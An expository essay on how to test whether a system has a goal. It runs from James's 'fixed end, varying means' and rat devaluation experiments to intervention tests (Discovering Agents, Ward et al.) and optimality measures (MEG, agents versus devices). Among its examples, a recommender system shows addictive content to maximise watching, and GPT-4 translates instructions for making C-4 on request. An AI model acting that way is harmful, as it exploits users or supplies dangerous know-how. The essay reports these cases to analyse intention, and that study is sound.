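# Measuring whether a system has a goal: tests of adaptation under intervention and scores of utility maximization

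## Varied means as the mark of a goal

A system is goal-directed when it acts in order to bring something about. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* takes it as obvious that a woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed and a pendulum coming to rest is not. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what goal-directedness consists in, a subject known as teleology (from the Greek *telos*, an end). Biologists attribute it to organisms and organs, and engineers to thermostats and homing missiles. In recent years, AI researchers have proposed ways to measure it in trained programs.

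Watching a system is often not enough to settle whether it has a goal. Suppose two small robots start on one side of a room, with a charging dock on the far side, a pillar in the middle and a box to the left of the pillar. Both robots go round the pillar on the right and dock. One runs a fixed program: right, forward, forward, left. The other uses a sensor to detect the box and goes round whichever side is clear. As long as the box stays put, nobody could tell the robots apart by their movements. If someone then pushes the box to the right of the pillar, the programmed robot drives into it and gets stuck, while the sensor robot goes round on the left and docks.

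Many philosophers hold that a system pursues a goal, rather than acting by reflex, only if it would use different means to the same end when circumstances called for it. This varied-means condition is also called means-variability or plasticity. Because the condition concerns what the system *would* do, a record of what it has done can support the claim that the system meets the condition but cannot fully establish it.

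### A fixed end and varying means

The classic statement comes from the psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever, though a short way round the edge would take them to the magnet. Romeo moves toward Juliet in as straight a line as the filings when nothing is in his way, but if a wall is built between them, he scales it or finds some other way round. James adds a cleaner comparison between air bubbles and a frog, which start out doing the same thing in the same place. The bubbles rise through a pail of water, and the frog swims up from the bottom for breath. If a jar of water is inverted over them, the bubbles lodge under the glass, while the frog explores, goes back down and comes out beneath the rim.

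James's phrase for this is "the fixed end, the varying means". In his cases, whatever lies between the system and the end varies, and the path varies with it, but the end must stay the same. In lifeless matter, by contrast, each change in the conditions yields a different final state. James went on to make the choice of means for a future end his criterion of mind, which is a stronger claim than a theory of goals needs. He also knew that useful results alone are weak evidence, since digestion and the growth of plants are useful to the organism, yet most people attribute them to automatic mechanism.

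For that reason, the physiologists James discusses altered the animal as well as its surroundings. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere mechanism could not do this, because if the irritated skin simply triggered the right leg, amputation would spoil the wiping and the left leg would not move. James grants that sometimes the stump does just wave in the air. Friedrich Goltz found that a brainless frog with one leg sewn up would still turn from its back onto its belly, using very different movements from the usual ones. James cited these physiologists for the principle they all relied on, and declined to say whether they were right to credit the frog's lower nervous centers with intelligence.

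Mid-twentieth-century philosophers of science, writing in the wake of cybernetics (the study of self-regulating machines), wanted to draw the same distinction without appealing to mind. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) describes their proposals. Richard Braithwaite, in the address *Teleological Explanation* (1947) and later in his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953), made plasticity the central notion. A system's behavior is plastic if it can reach the same end state along different causal paths or from different initial positions. On the reading Tugby reports, "initial positions" means different environmental conditions, not just different spots in one environment. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (2023), gives the example of a rat that reaches the food at the center of a maze whichever entrance the experimenter uses. Moderate changes in where it starts have little effect on where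 it ends up. Braithwaite does not require the system to correct itself on the way.

Ernest Nagel added that requirement and called it persistence. If one path to the goal is blocked, the system takes another. To formalize the idea, he considers a system S in an environment E, with a goal state G that is distinctive of S rather than accidental. The state of S at a given moment consists of the states of its components A, B, C and so on. When S is in G, a *primary variation* is a change in one component that would take S out of G if all the others stayed as they were. S is "directively organized" toward G if, whenever such a variation occurs, the other components change so that S is still in G at some later time, or on its way back. A further variable represents changes in the environment.

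Bedau gives the example of mammalian blood, whose water content stays near 90 percent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that can change. When the animal drinks, the concentration would rise if both rates stayed constant, but they change and the concentration returns to about 90 percent. Nagel thus requires that some component or some feature of the environment change, and that other components change to compensate, while G stays the same. Systems differ in the range of changes they can compensate for, so directive organization comes in degrees. Tugby notes that Braithwaite and the cyberneticists took the same view, partly because any exact threshold would seem arbitrary.

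### Marbles, thermostats and the number of mechanisms

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if nudged, it rolls back. Its behavior looks both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone believes that it has a goal. Nagel conceded, in a passage that Bedau quotes, that without a further condition his label would fit nearly every process that restores an equilibrium, and so would not distinguish anything.

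His remedy was to require the variables of the system to be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. The Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine, passes this test. When it is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the link between them comes from how the machine was built and not from a law of nature. Bedau answers that the marble in the bowl passes too, because nothing brings the marble back if the bowl is shattered. He tries several refinements of the test, and for most of them he finds another pendulum that passes without having a goal. One has a steel bob with a magnet underneath, so that two independent forces restore it to its resting position. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to explain goals without appealing to value.

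Kodaj has a simpler reply, which seems more useful for testing a system. If barriers are built on the inner surface of the bowl, the marble gets stuck on its way down, whereas a rat would go round them. The barriers serve the same purpose as James's card. The marble copes with nudges and new starting places but fails when the tester changes something else. A verdict of "plastic" is therefore of little use until one knows which changes the tester made. The problem of degree remains, since some barriers would stop the rat as well. Tugby doubts that theorists should have worked so hard to exclude the marble, since they could have called it goal-directed to a very low degree.

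Kodaj also addresses a problem Israel Scheffler raised about identifying the goal. If the rat always defecates after feeding, its behavior is plastic and persistent with respect to defecating too, so observing it under ordinary conditions cannot show which of the two is the goal. Kodaj proposes preventing the rat from defecating and seeing whether it still goes to the food.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses variety in behavior to help decide when it is legitimate to explain that behavior by thoughts and wants. A thermostat that "tries" to keep a room close to 68 degrees closes its switch at 66 and opens it at 70, and this one mechanical generalization covers everything the goal would explain. Bennett thinks the mechanical account should then prevail. An animal that runs, digs, climbs or keeps still to get food is different, because no single mechanism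 unites just those episodes, and only the goal shows what they have in common. He calls this the unity condition. It depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone has found it.

Christopher Peacocke objected that on Bennett's view, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not want them. Bennett accepts this if one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, as may be true of a chameleon's tongue. But he denies it if the creature makes the same movement in response to many kinds of evidence, such as sights, sounds and smells. His condition therefore differs from James's, because a system could meet it through varied inputs while using the same means every time. Bennett also rejects the thermostat as an example of goal-directedness, though cyberneticists counted it among their model cases.

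### What varied means have to do with wanting

A common family of theories explains desire through action. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, an organism desires *p* if it is disposed to act to bring about *p*. The theory requires only a disposition because people often want things without trying to get them. Someone may crave a mango but be unwilling to go shopping for one just then. She still has the desire, since she would get a mango if it were more convenient.

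The theory also depends on the phrase "so as to bring about". A knee has a disposition to jerk when a doctor taps it, and the jerk reliably raises the foot. If a reliable movement with a reliable effect were enough, every reflex would be a desire for its own usual result. To exclude reflexes, the theorist has to tie the disposition to the outcome and let the movement vary. If the usual movement would no longer produce *p* but another would, a creature disposed toward *p* itself should switch, while one disposed toward the movement would carry on as before. Anyone who holds the action-based theory therefore has a reason to accept the varied-means condition, which nearly follows from it.

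Varied means are an imperfect mark of a goal, because what a system does also depends on its abilities and information. In Bennett's formula, a system does what it *thinks* will bring about what it wants. If Romeo does not know about the gate in the wall, he will stand in front of the wall, and his failure to use the gate is not evidence that he doesn't love Juliet. If a test changes the environment but gives the system no way to detect the change, a system that has the goal may fail the test only because it doesn't know about the change.

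Critics such as John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon object that judging something good or obligatory can also move a person to act, without any prior desire. A man who thinks he ought to visit his aunt will take the bus when the trains stop, whether or not he wants to see her. If the critics are right, we cannot tell from varied means whether a person acts from desire or duty. This is a much bigger problem for theories of desire than for an account of goals, because the man has the goal of visiting his aunt either way.

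### Three readings of the condition

"When circumstances call for it" can mean several things, and a system may pass on one reading and fail on another.

- **Changed circumstances.** The system meets a new situation or obstacle while its actions keep their usual effects: Romeo finds a wall in his way and climbs it.
- **Changed consequences.** The same action now leads somewhere else: someone crosses the control wires of a model car, and its driver learns to push the stick left in order to go right.
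- **Changed value.** The end itself moves, disappears or loses its worth: a rat that has eaten its fill stops running to the food.

The texts give far more support to varying a system's circumstances than to varying the consequences of its actions. James's examples of the wall and the jar vary circumstances, and Braithwaite's plasticity, which concerns variety in initial conditions, is entirely of this kind. The operations on frogs come closer to changing consequences, since amputation stops the usual movement from having its usual effect. But the frog only has to try another movement, whereas a driver whose wires are crossed has to choose the movement that used to take him the wrong way. Nagel's analysis allows for this case. Crossing a wire changes a component, and if the system compensates, that change belongs to the range over which the system is directively organized. But Nagel does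 not require the range to include it.

None of the three writers requires a test in which the value of the end changes. They all hold the end fixed, which lets them recognize that the means vary. James does remark that the irritant makes the end desired, which suggests that the frog would stop wiping once the acid was gone, but a reflex would also stop when its stimulus did.

The argument for testing goals by changing the consequences of actions comes more from the theory of desire than from these texts. If a creature has a disposition to act *so as to bring about* something, its choice of action should depend on what the action brings about. The most direct way to check this is to change what the action brings about and give the creature a chance to notice.

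### The robots in formal terms

To introduce a few more terms that the formal measures need, we can model the two robots' room as a gridworld, a board of cells on which a system moves one step at a time. The grid is three cells by three, with the pillar in the center, the robot in the bottom middle cell and the dock in the top middle cell. Each route around the pillar takes four moves. The box blocks either the left or the right route, and the robot issues a single command, L or R, that fixes its route.

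A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each thing the system may observe, the probability of each action. The programmed robot's policy is "R, whatever the position of the box". The sensor robot's policy is "away from the box". A robot that chose its command by tossing a coin would also have a policy, with probability one half for each command.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for those that the system is supposed to prefer. Here let U be 1 if the robot docks and 0 if it does not. *Expected utility* is the average of U, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If P(b) is the probability of box position b, and π(a | b) is the probability that policy π gives to command a in that position, then

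EU(π) = Σ_b P(b) Σ_a π(a | b) U(a, b).

If the box is on the left in nine runs out of ten, the programmed robot has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The sensor robot has an expected utility of 1, and the coin-tosser has 0.5.

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In this room the box affects the command (for the sensor robot), the command affects the route, and the route and the box together affect whether the robot docks. An *intervention* is an outside change to one part of such a system, made to see what else changes. Pushing the box across is an intervention on the box. Crossing the robot's wires, so that R now sends it left, changes how the route depends on the command. Such a change is a *mechanism intervention* if it lasts and the robot can learn about it before settling on a policy.

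In the results below, 1 means a robot docks and 0 means it doesn't. A third robot, the relearning robot, has a box sensor and can also find out what its commands do before it settles on a policy.

| | Box left | Box right | Box left, wires crossed | Box right, wires crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed robot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor robot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relearning robot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

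The sensor robot seemed to pursue a goal when only the box moved, but it never docks once the wires are crossed. The programmed robot docks in one of the crossed-wire cases, but only by accident. The sensor robot counts as having a goal if the condition refers to changed circumstances, but only the relearning robot does if the condition refers to changes in the consequences of its actions.

If the box stood on the left in every observed run, all three robots have a perfect record. Their policies differ only under conditions that nobody observed. The record also fits more than one utility function. If the programmed robot gets a utility of 1 for setting off to the right and 0 otherwise, it scores perfectly wherever the box stands. Crossing the wires distinguishes this perfect score from having the goal of going right, because a system with that goal would change its command.

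Two families of formal measures start from these notions. Under an intervention measure, a system is goal-directed if its policy adapts when somebody changes the effects of its actions. The AI researcher Zachary Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this idea. An optimality measure scores how well one can predict or compress a system's behavior by supposing that it maximizes a utility function. This approach descends from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

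## The intervention view: would the system act differently if its actions had other effects?

Crossing a robot's control wires is a variant of an experiment that psychologists have run on rats for more than forty years. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food. Two explanations fit this behavior equally well. The rat may press because it wants the food and knows that pressing brings it. Alternatively, each time food follows a press, it may strengthen a connection between the sight of the lever and the pressing movement. If so, the food built a habit during training, and the rat now presses simply because it is in front of the lever. Watching a trained rat cannot show which explanation is right, just as watching the robots dock could not show which of them had a goal.

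### Devalued food and free food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished the two accounts by changing the food's value after training. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that arrived whether they pressed or not. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. The experimenters then paired one food with illness, so that the experimental group came to dislike the food it had worked for and the control group came to dislike the free one. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it now produced nothing. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

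The final test had to take place without food. If pressing had still delivered the food, the rats might have stopped because each press now had an unpleasant result. Without it, they could press less only by combining two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was no longer good. Sluggishness from illness can't explain the difference between the groups, since the control rats had also been ill and learned to dislike something. When the rats later relearned to press, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two groups had aversions of comparable strength.

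This procedure, called outcome devaluation, does not always have the same result. Rats often keep pressing the lever after the food has lost its value if they have pressed it for a very long time, or if they are on a schedule where pressing faster hardly increases the amount of food. Psychologists say the pressing has become a habit. A test result therefore applies to a behavior at a given stage, and the same rat can pass the test with the same lever in its first week and fail it later.

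A companion test leaves the value of the outcome alone and changes what the press does. Suppose that in any one second a press brings water with probability 0.05, and that no water comes otherwise. The contingency, meaning the difference that pressing makes, is

ΔP = P(water | press) − P(water | no press) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05.

The experimenter then adds free water, also with probability 0.05, in the seconds when the rat does not press. Water still follows a press as often as before, but ΔP is now zero. Lynn Hammond's *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior* (1980) reports that thirsty rats pressed much less after this change. This is hard to explain if water merely strengthens whatever movement comes before it. However, the rats might have pressed less because they were busy drinking the free water. To address this, later experimenters trained rats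 to make two responses for two different foods and then gave one of the foods for free. The response that earned that food declined more than the other one.

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson combined the two tests into a two-part criterion. To explain an action by a goal, one must show that the action depends on both the animal's desire for the outcome and its belief that the action causes the outcome. Devaluation tests the desire by changing the outcome's value, and contingency degradation tests the belief by changing the action's consequences.

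The belief criterion excludes some behavior that looks goal-directed. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a food cup moved away from them twice as fast as they ran toward it, and came toward them twice as fast as they ran away. To eat, a chick had to run away from the food, but the chicks kept chasing it. Outside the runway they would have reached food from many starting points, so they would have met Braithwaite's requirement of plasticity. But they were apparently insensitive to the effects of their running.

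An animal can also fail because it has had no chance to learn about the change. Rats that learned to press for a new food while full did not press more when experimenters later tested them hungry, unless they had first eaten that food while hungry. They had to learn what the food was worth to them in that state. Anybody who tests a machine faces the same complication.

### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; later published in *Artificial Intelligence*) extended this test to anything that a causal graph can describe. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, based on the idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects a certain profit, so it would charge a different price if its customers were more sensitive to price and it knew this. A rock that happens to fit a pipe also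 produces a definite result, but it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider.

The main advantage of this definition is that a tester doesn't need to assume in advance what the system wants, or even which part of it makes the decisions. It also applies to a system that makes a single choice between two options, even though many different rules could have produced such a short record.

Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, a variable called D. Because there is ice on the floor, it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. Its position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Its chance of success if it chooses right is

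pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and its chance if it chooses left is 0.30. In general, choosing right is better by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The best choice therefore depends on whether p and q lie on the same side of one half.

| | Cheese on the right with probability 0.9 | Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes where it chose with probability 0.75 | Choose right | Choose left |
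| Mouse goes where it chose with probability 0.25 | Choose left | Choose right |

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, a mouse that knows this will switch from right to left. It will also switch if the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips. Moving the cheese is a case of changed value, because the goal is now somewhere else, while changing the ice is a case of changed consequences.

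To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. D, X and U are *object-level* variables, which take a value each time the mouse runs. Each has a *mechanism* variable, which fixes how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the location probability q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Ordinary causal diagrams assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the slipperiness of the ice does not affect where somebody puts the cheese. The mouse's policy is an exception because it depends on both p and q, and the procedure for finding agents looks for such exceptions.

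### From changes to goals

The tester first finds the arrows of the graph. For any two variables W and V, the tester sets all the others to some values, changes W, and observes whether the distribution of V changes. If it does for any setting of the others, the tester draws an arrow from W to V. The tester must change only one variable at a time. If both p and q changed, going from the top left of the table to the bottom right, the mouse would still choose right and would seem not to care about either. The tester must also try several settings of the other variables before concluding that there is no arrow. For example, if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice.

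For the mouse, this gives arrows from D to X, from X to U, and from each mechanism to its own variable. It also gives arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the mouse's policy, which show that the mouse adapts to the ice and to the location of the cheese. These two arrows do not yet distinguish a final goal, which the mouse pursues for its own sake, from an intermediate goal, which it pursues only because that leads to something else.

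To find the final goal, the tester cuts a variable off from what lies downstream of it. Suppose the tester gives the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it ends up. Its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, and once the mouse has learned this, it stops adapting to the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a means. Nothing in the model lies downstream of the cheese, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse keeps adapting to changes in the cheese's location. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if the response survives this cut but disappears when the tester cuts off the effects of the choice itself, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whichever way it heads. A mouse that was adapting in order to get cheese should then stop responding to the cheese's location, because its choice no longer makes any difference.

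This check serves the same purpose as Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. A second mouse might always head for the side where the cheese has usually been, regardless of what its movements do. When the experimenter moves the cheese, this mouse changes direction just as the first one does, but it still does so when its direction has no effect on where it ends up. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and the check does not count the second mouse as pursuing the cheese. Like Hershberger's chicks, the mouse responds to the food but not to the relation between its movements and the food.

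A variable is then labelled a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable, which matches the diagram most people would draw.

The procedure is more useful when the right diagram isn't obvious. Many reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error to increase a reward, consist of an actor and a critic. The critic estimates the reward of each available action, and the actor uses these estimates to choose an action. Together they try to obtain reward, so a diagram that shows only the critic as an agent, whose aim is to make accurate estimates, wrongly suggests that the program has no incentive to influence the world. When Kenton and colleagues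 apply their procedure to the whole program, they find two agents. The critic's policy responds when actions start to have different effects on the world. The actor's policy responds only to the critic's estimates, as long as the critic's policy stays fixed. If one treats the program as a single unit, its incentive to control the reward becomes visible.

### What the theorem proves

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the right diagram, given five assumptions:

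1. The decisions and utilities of each agent form a connected group of their own. Every agent can influence something it cares about, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Whatever mechanisms the tester imposes, every agent adopts the policy that is best for it, given what the other agents do.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent chooses among them by a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
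4. Only decisions respond to other mechanisms in the way that terminal arrows record.
5. The tester can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof shows where it uses these assumptions. Take any decision that can influence some utility. The tester makes each variable on the path between them copy the one before it, so that the utility is 1 if the agent chooses option 1 and 0 otherwise. An optimal agent chooses option 1, and switches when the tester reverses the utility. If the tester cuts off the effects of the decision, all policies become equally good, and the agent's fixed order for breaking ties keeps its choice the same. The arrow from utility to decision is therefore terminal. Conversely, if a variable is not a utility and the tester has cut it off from everything downstream, changing its mechanism cannot affect how well any policy does, so an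 optimal agent with a fixed order for ties will ignore the change.

The theorem shows that if a system consists of agents with decisions and utilities, and the five assumptions hold, experiments of this kind will reveal which variables are decisions and which are utilities. It does not prove that whatever adapts in this way has a goal in some independent sense. Kenton and colleagues support that claim with their argument about reasons and with examples. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still detects a decision if the model contains something the agent cares about enough, some available change would alter the agent's best policy, and the agent can respond. But the procedure may then also label variables as decisions when they are not.

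Kenton and colleagues also describe what happens when the first assumption fails. If a person and a robot helper have the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. If each of two agents can affect only the other's payoff, one of them may drop out of the diagram. They consider the other four assumptions more benign.

The assumption of optimal play seems the most demanding to me of the lot, and no real animal satisfies it.

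The definition requires only that a system would adapt, but the theorem covers only systems that adapt perfectly to every change. A mouse might follow the cheese when it moves but never work out that the ice has changed. It would meet the varied-means condition over part of the range, and Nagel would have counted it as directively organized over that part. The theorem does not guarantee how the procedure will classify this mouse.

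The system must also be able to learn of the change before it settles on a policy. Kenton and colleagues assume that the mouse finds out through repeated trials, while a human can be told. For the same reason, they count a thermostat, or a trained program whose parameters no longer change, as an agent only together with the process that designed or trained it.

### Acting in order to cause something

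Showing that a system adapts does not show which effects of its actions it was aiming at. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related counterfactual test for this. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by choosing one action over another if the other action would have been just as good for it had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. He would leave the garage alone if the money were certain to arrive, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed, so destroying the car was a side effect.

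Guaranteeing an outcome is like giving a rat free water, since neither result depends on the action any more. The test also covers intermediate goals. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them.

An agent may need several reasons to act. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. If just one of them were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she might still give to get the other two. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good. They require the set to be minimal, because otherwise the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about, could be added to it and would count as intended.

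In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π when it could have followed π′. It intends the outcomes Y if Y is a minimal set for which

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y held at the values it would have had under π).

They also restrict Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice matters. Suppose a recommender system earns 1 whenever a user watches a video. Half of the users like comedy, the other half like drama, and everyone watches addictive content. Always showing addictive content earns 1 on average, while always showing comedy earns 0.5. If the drama lovers were certain to watch anyway, always showing comedy would also earn 1, so getting them to watch is part of the reason for choosing addictive content. If some users fall asleep with the app running, the system earns its reward from them whatever it shows, so it does not intend that they "watch".

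This version refers to the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which a tester usually cannot inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral version, which represents the agent by a *policy oracle*, a function that gives its policy under each intervention. The agent behaviorally intends an outcome if its policy changes when the tester guarantees that outcome, again with the requirement of a minimal set. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and switches policy only for a strictly higher utility. *Discovering Agents* also relies on a demanding assumption about optimal play, for much the same reason. Without that assumption, the guarantee could change the agent's policy for reasons unrelated to its aims.

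Ward and colleagues first demonstrate their test on CoinRun, a video game in which the player normally starts on the left and finds a coin at the far right. Earlier experimenters had trained one program with the coin always at the right-hand end and another with the coin in varying places. When they put a coin directly in front of the first program, it carried on to the end of the level, but the second program stopped heading for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second program intended to get the coin and the first did not. They admit that checking every possible minimal set is infeasible, so the result for the first program shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. Also, neither program learned anything during the test, and both could see the coin on the screen. The experiment therefore tests how a fixed policy responds to changed circumstances, not whether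 the program would adopt a new policy if its actions had other effects.

They also tested the language model GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioral definition, GPT-4 had intended for an ambulance to be on its way. In another test, the instructions gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and it kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the conversation toward monkeys and then bananas, as one would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" was an intermediate goal.

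One of their own cases shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make explosives. A more plausible explanation is that the added sentence not only guaranteed that outcome but also drew attention to what the text was about. The same worry applies to the ambulance example, since a message that help is coming also changes which advice is sensible. An experimenter can give a rat free water without telling it anything else, but it is hard to change one fact in a conversation and leave everything else alone. These are also single exchanges, so they do not establish how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way.

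Such cases suggest looking inside the system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Learning Representations, proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about a goal. It places simple physical systems, organisms and AI programs on a continuum. The paper's requirement is stricter than that of Kenton and colleagues, whose definition covers any system that adapts, whatever produces the adaptation. It would exclude a system that adapts in all the right ways without storing anything recognizable as a goal. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether having a goal is a matter of what a system would do or of how it is built. The varied-means condition by itself concerns only what a system would do.

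### Does the verdict depend on the labels?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises several objections to *Discovering Agents* in support of its own optimality measure, MEG. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers, so the objections come from people who know the method well.

Their main objection is that the definition doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms. They describe a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then goes toward it or away from it. If the modeler draws the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that affects the mouse's movement, the graph contains no mechanism variables and the procedure finds no agent. If the modeler draws essentially the same causal structure but labels some variables as mechanisms, the procedure finds an agent, so the result depends on the modeler's choice of labels.

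Kenton and colleagues' interpretation of the distinction offers a reply. Suppose the mouse is put in the same small world repeatedly and adapts only on the basis of earlier runs. An object-level intervention changes something in a single run after the mouse has finished learning, such as where the cheese is. A mechanism intervention changes something in every run, such as what happens when the mouse steps left, so the mouse can learn about the change. The experimenter then measures the mouse's policy by watching many runs once the policy has stopped changing. On this reading, whether a variable is a mechanism depends on what the experimenter does.

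If this is right, the graph without mechanism variables describes an experiment in which nobody has yet made the relevant change, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't an agent. To find out whether the mouse is one, the experimenter would have to reverse the effects of its movements over many runs and see whether it learns to step away from the cheese in order to reach it. A mouse that learns this counts as an agent, and one that behaves like Hershberger's chicks does not, even though both go straight to the cheese at first.

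The reply does not completely remove the modeler's choice, because the modeler still has to decide what counts as one run. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. If the diagram shows two successive choices separately, the policy at the second depends on the option and the reward at the first, which are ordinary variables. A direct arrow between mechanisms appears only if the modeler leaves out the first choice and its reward, then merges the two rounds into one. Trials supply a natural division for an animal in a laboratory, but a system that learns continuously, or within a single conversation, may have several reasonable divisions, which may lead to different verdicts. MacDermott and colleagues are therefore right that the labels need a justification, but it can come from facts about when the system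 can learn.

They also object that the verdict is yes or no, whereas goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. This is true of the official definition. The procedure also shows which changes a system adapts to, so one could compare systems by the range of those changes, as Nagel did. But Kenton and colleagues provide no scale for this, and a mouse that adapts after ten runs gets the same label as one that needs ten thousand.

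Another fair objection is that the method is hard to run. Even if each of the six variables in the mouse example could take only two values, checking 30 ordered pairs under 16 settings of the remaining variables would take up to 480 comparisons. Many of them would require the mouse to learn its task afresh, and measuring a policy exactly would take infinitely many runs. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient search methods exist, and they expect the procedure to be most practical in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. They also use it as a thought experiment for checking diagrams, as with the actor and the critic. This requires no experiments but relies on the modeler's judgment about how the system would adapt.

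MEG scores a system on the situations it actually meets, and MacDermott and colleagues say its primary drawback is that it doesn't generalize beyond them. They suggest that looking at behavior under interventions, as in *Discovering Agents*, may make it possible to distinguish true goals from spurious ones that just happened to predict behavior in the original situations.

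## The optimality view as a choice between two descriptions

Someone who plays chess against a computer usually assumes that it wants to win and can see the board, and expects the move a sensible player with that aim would make, rather than thinking about its program. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which here means treating the program as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He set out the underlying idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and in his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) he counts any system that one can predict and explain this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

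Dennett's rough rule is to give a system the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs. He contrasts this strategy with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts from how the system is meant to work. In a passage that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, he calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one can discern it only by adopting the strategy and seeing how well it predicts.

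Under Kenton and colleagues' approach, the test is whether a mouse would change its policy if its movements had different effects. Under Dennett's, it is whether "it is trying to get the cheese" is a good way to predict what the mouse does. But "it wants to reach the ground" correctly predicts that a dropped stone will fall, so correct predictions are evidence of a goal only if the description with the goal predicts better, or more simply, than one without it.

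### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step, and describe it in two ways. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn". An *agent* description specifies a utility function, and the outputs are those that would maximize it. They present devices as the counterpart of Dennett's physical stance, although a rule about turning at walls seems closer to the design stance, since it can be used without simulating any physics.

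Orseau and colleagues take their informal examples from Dennett. Newton's laws describe a thrown stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays go. This network can play at a high level without searching ahead. A device description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think the intentional stance can fit even a purely reactive system very well. Under the definition of Kenton and colleagues, the trained network alone would not be an agent.

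To compare the descriptions, an observer gives each device *d* a prior weight w_d and each utility function *u* a prior weight w_u, with the weights in each family adding up to 1. The probability of the recorded outputs under each family is then a weighted average:

M_dev = Σ_d w_d P(outputs | inputs, d)

M_agt = Σ_u w_u P(outputs | inputs, u)

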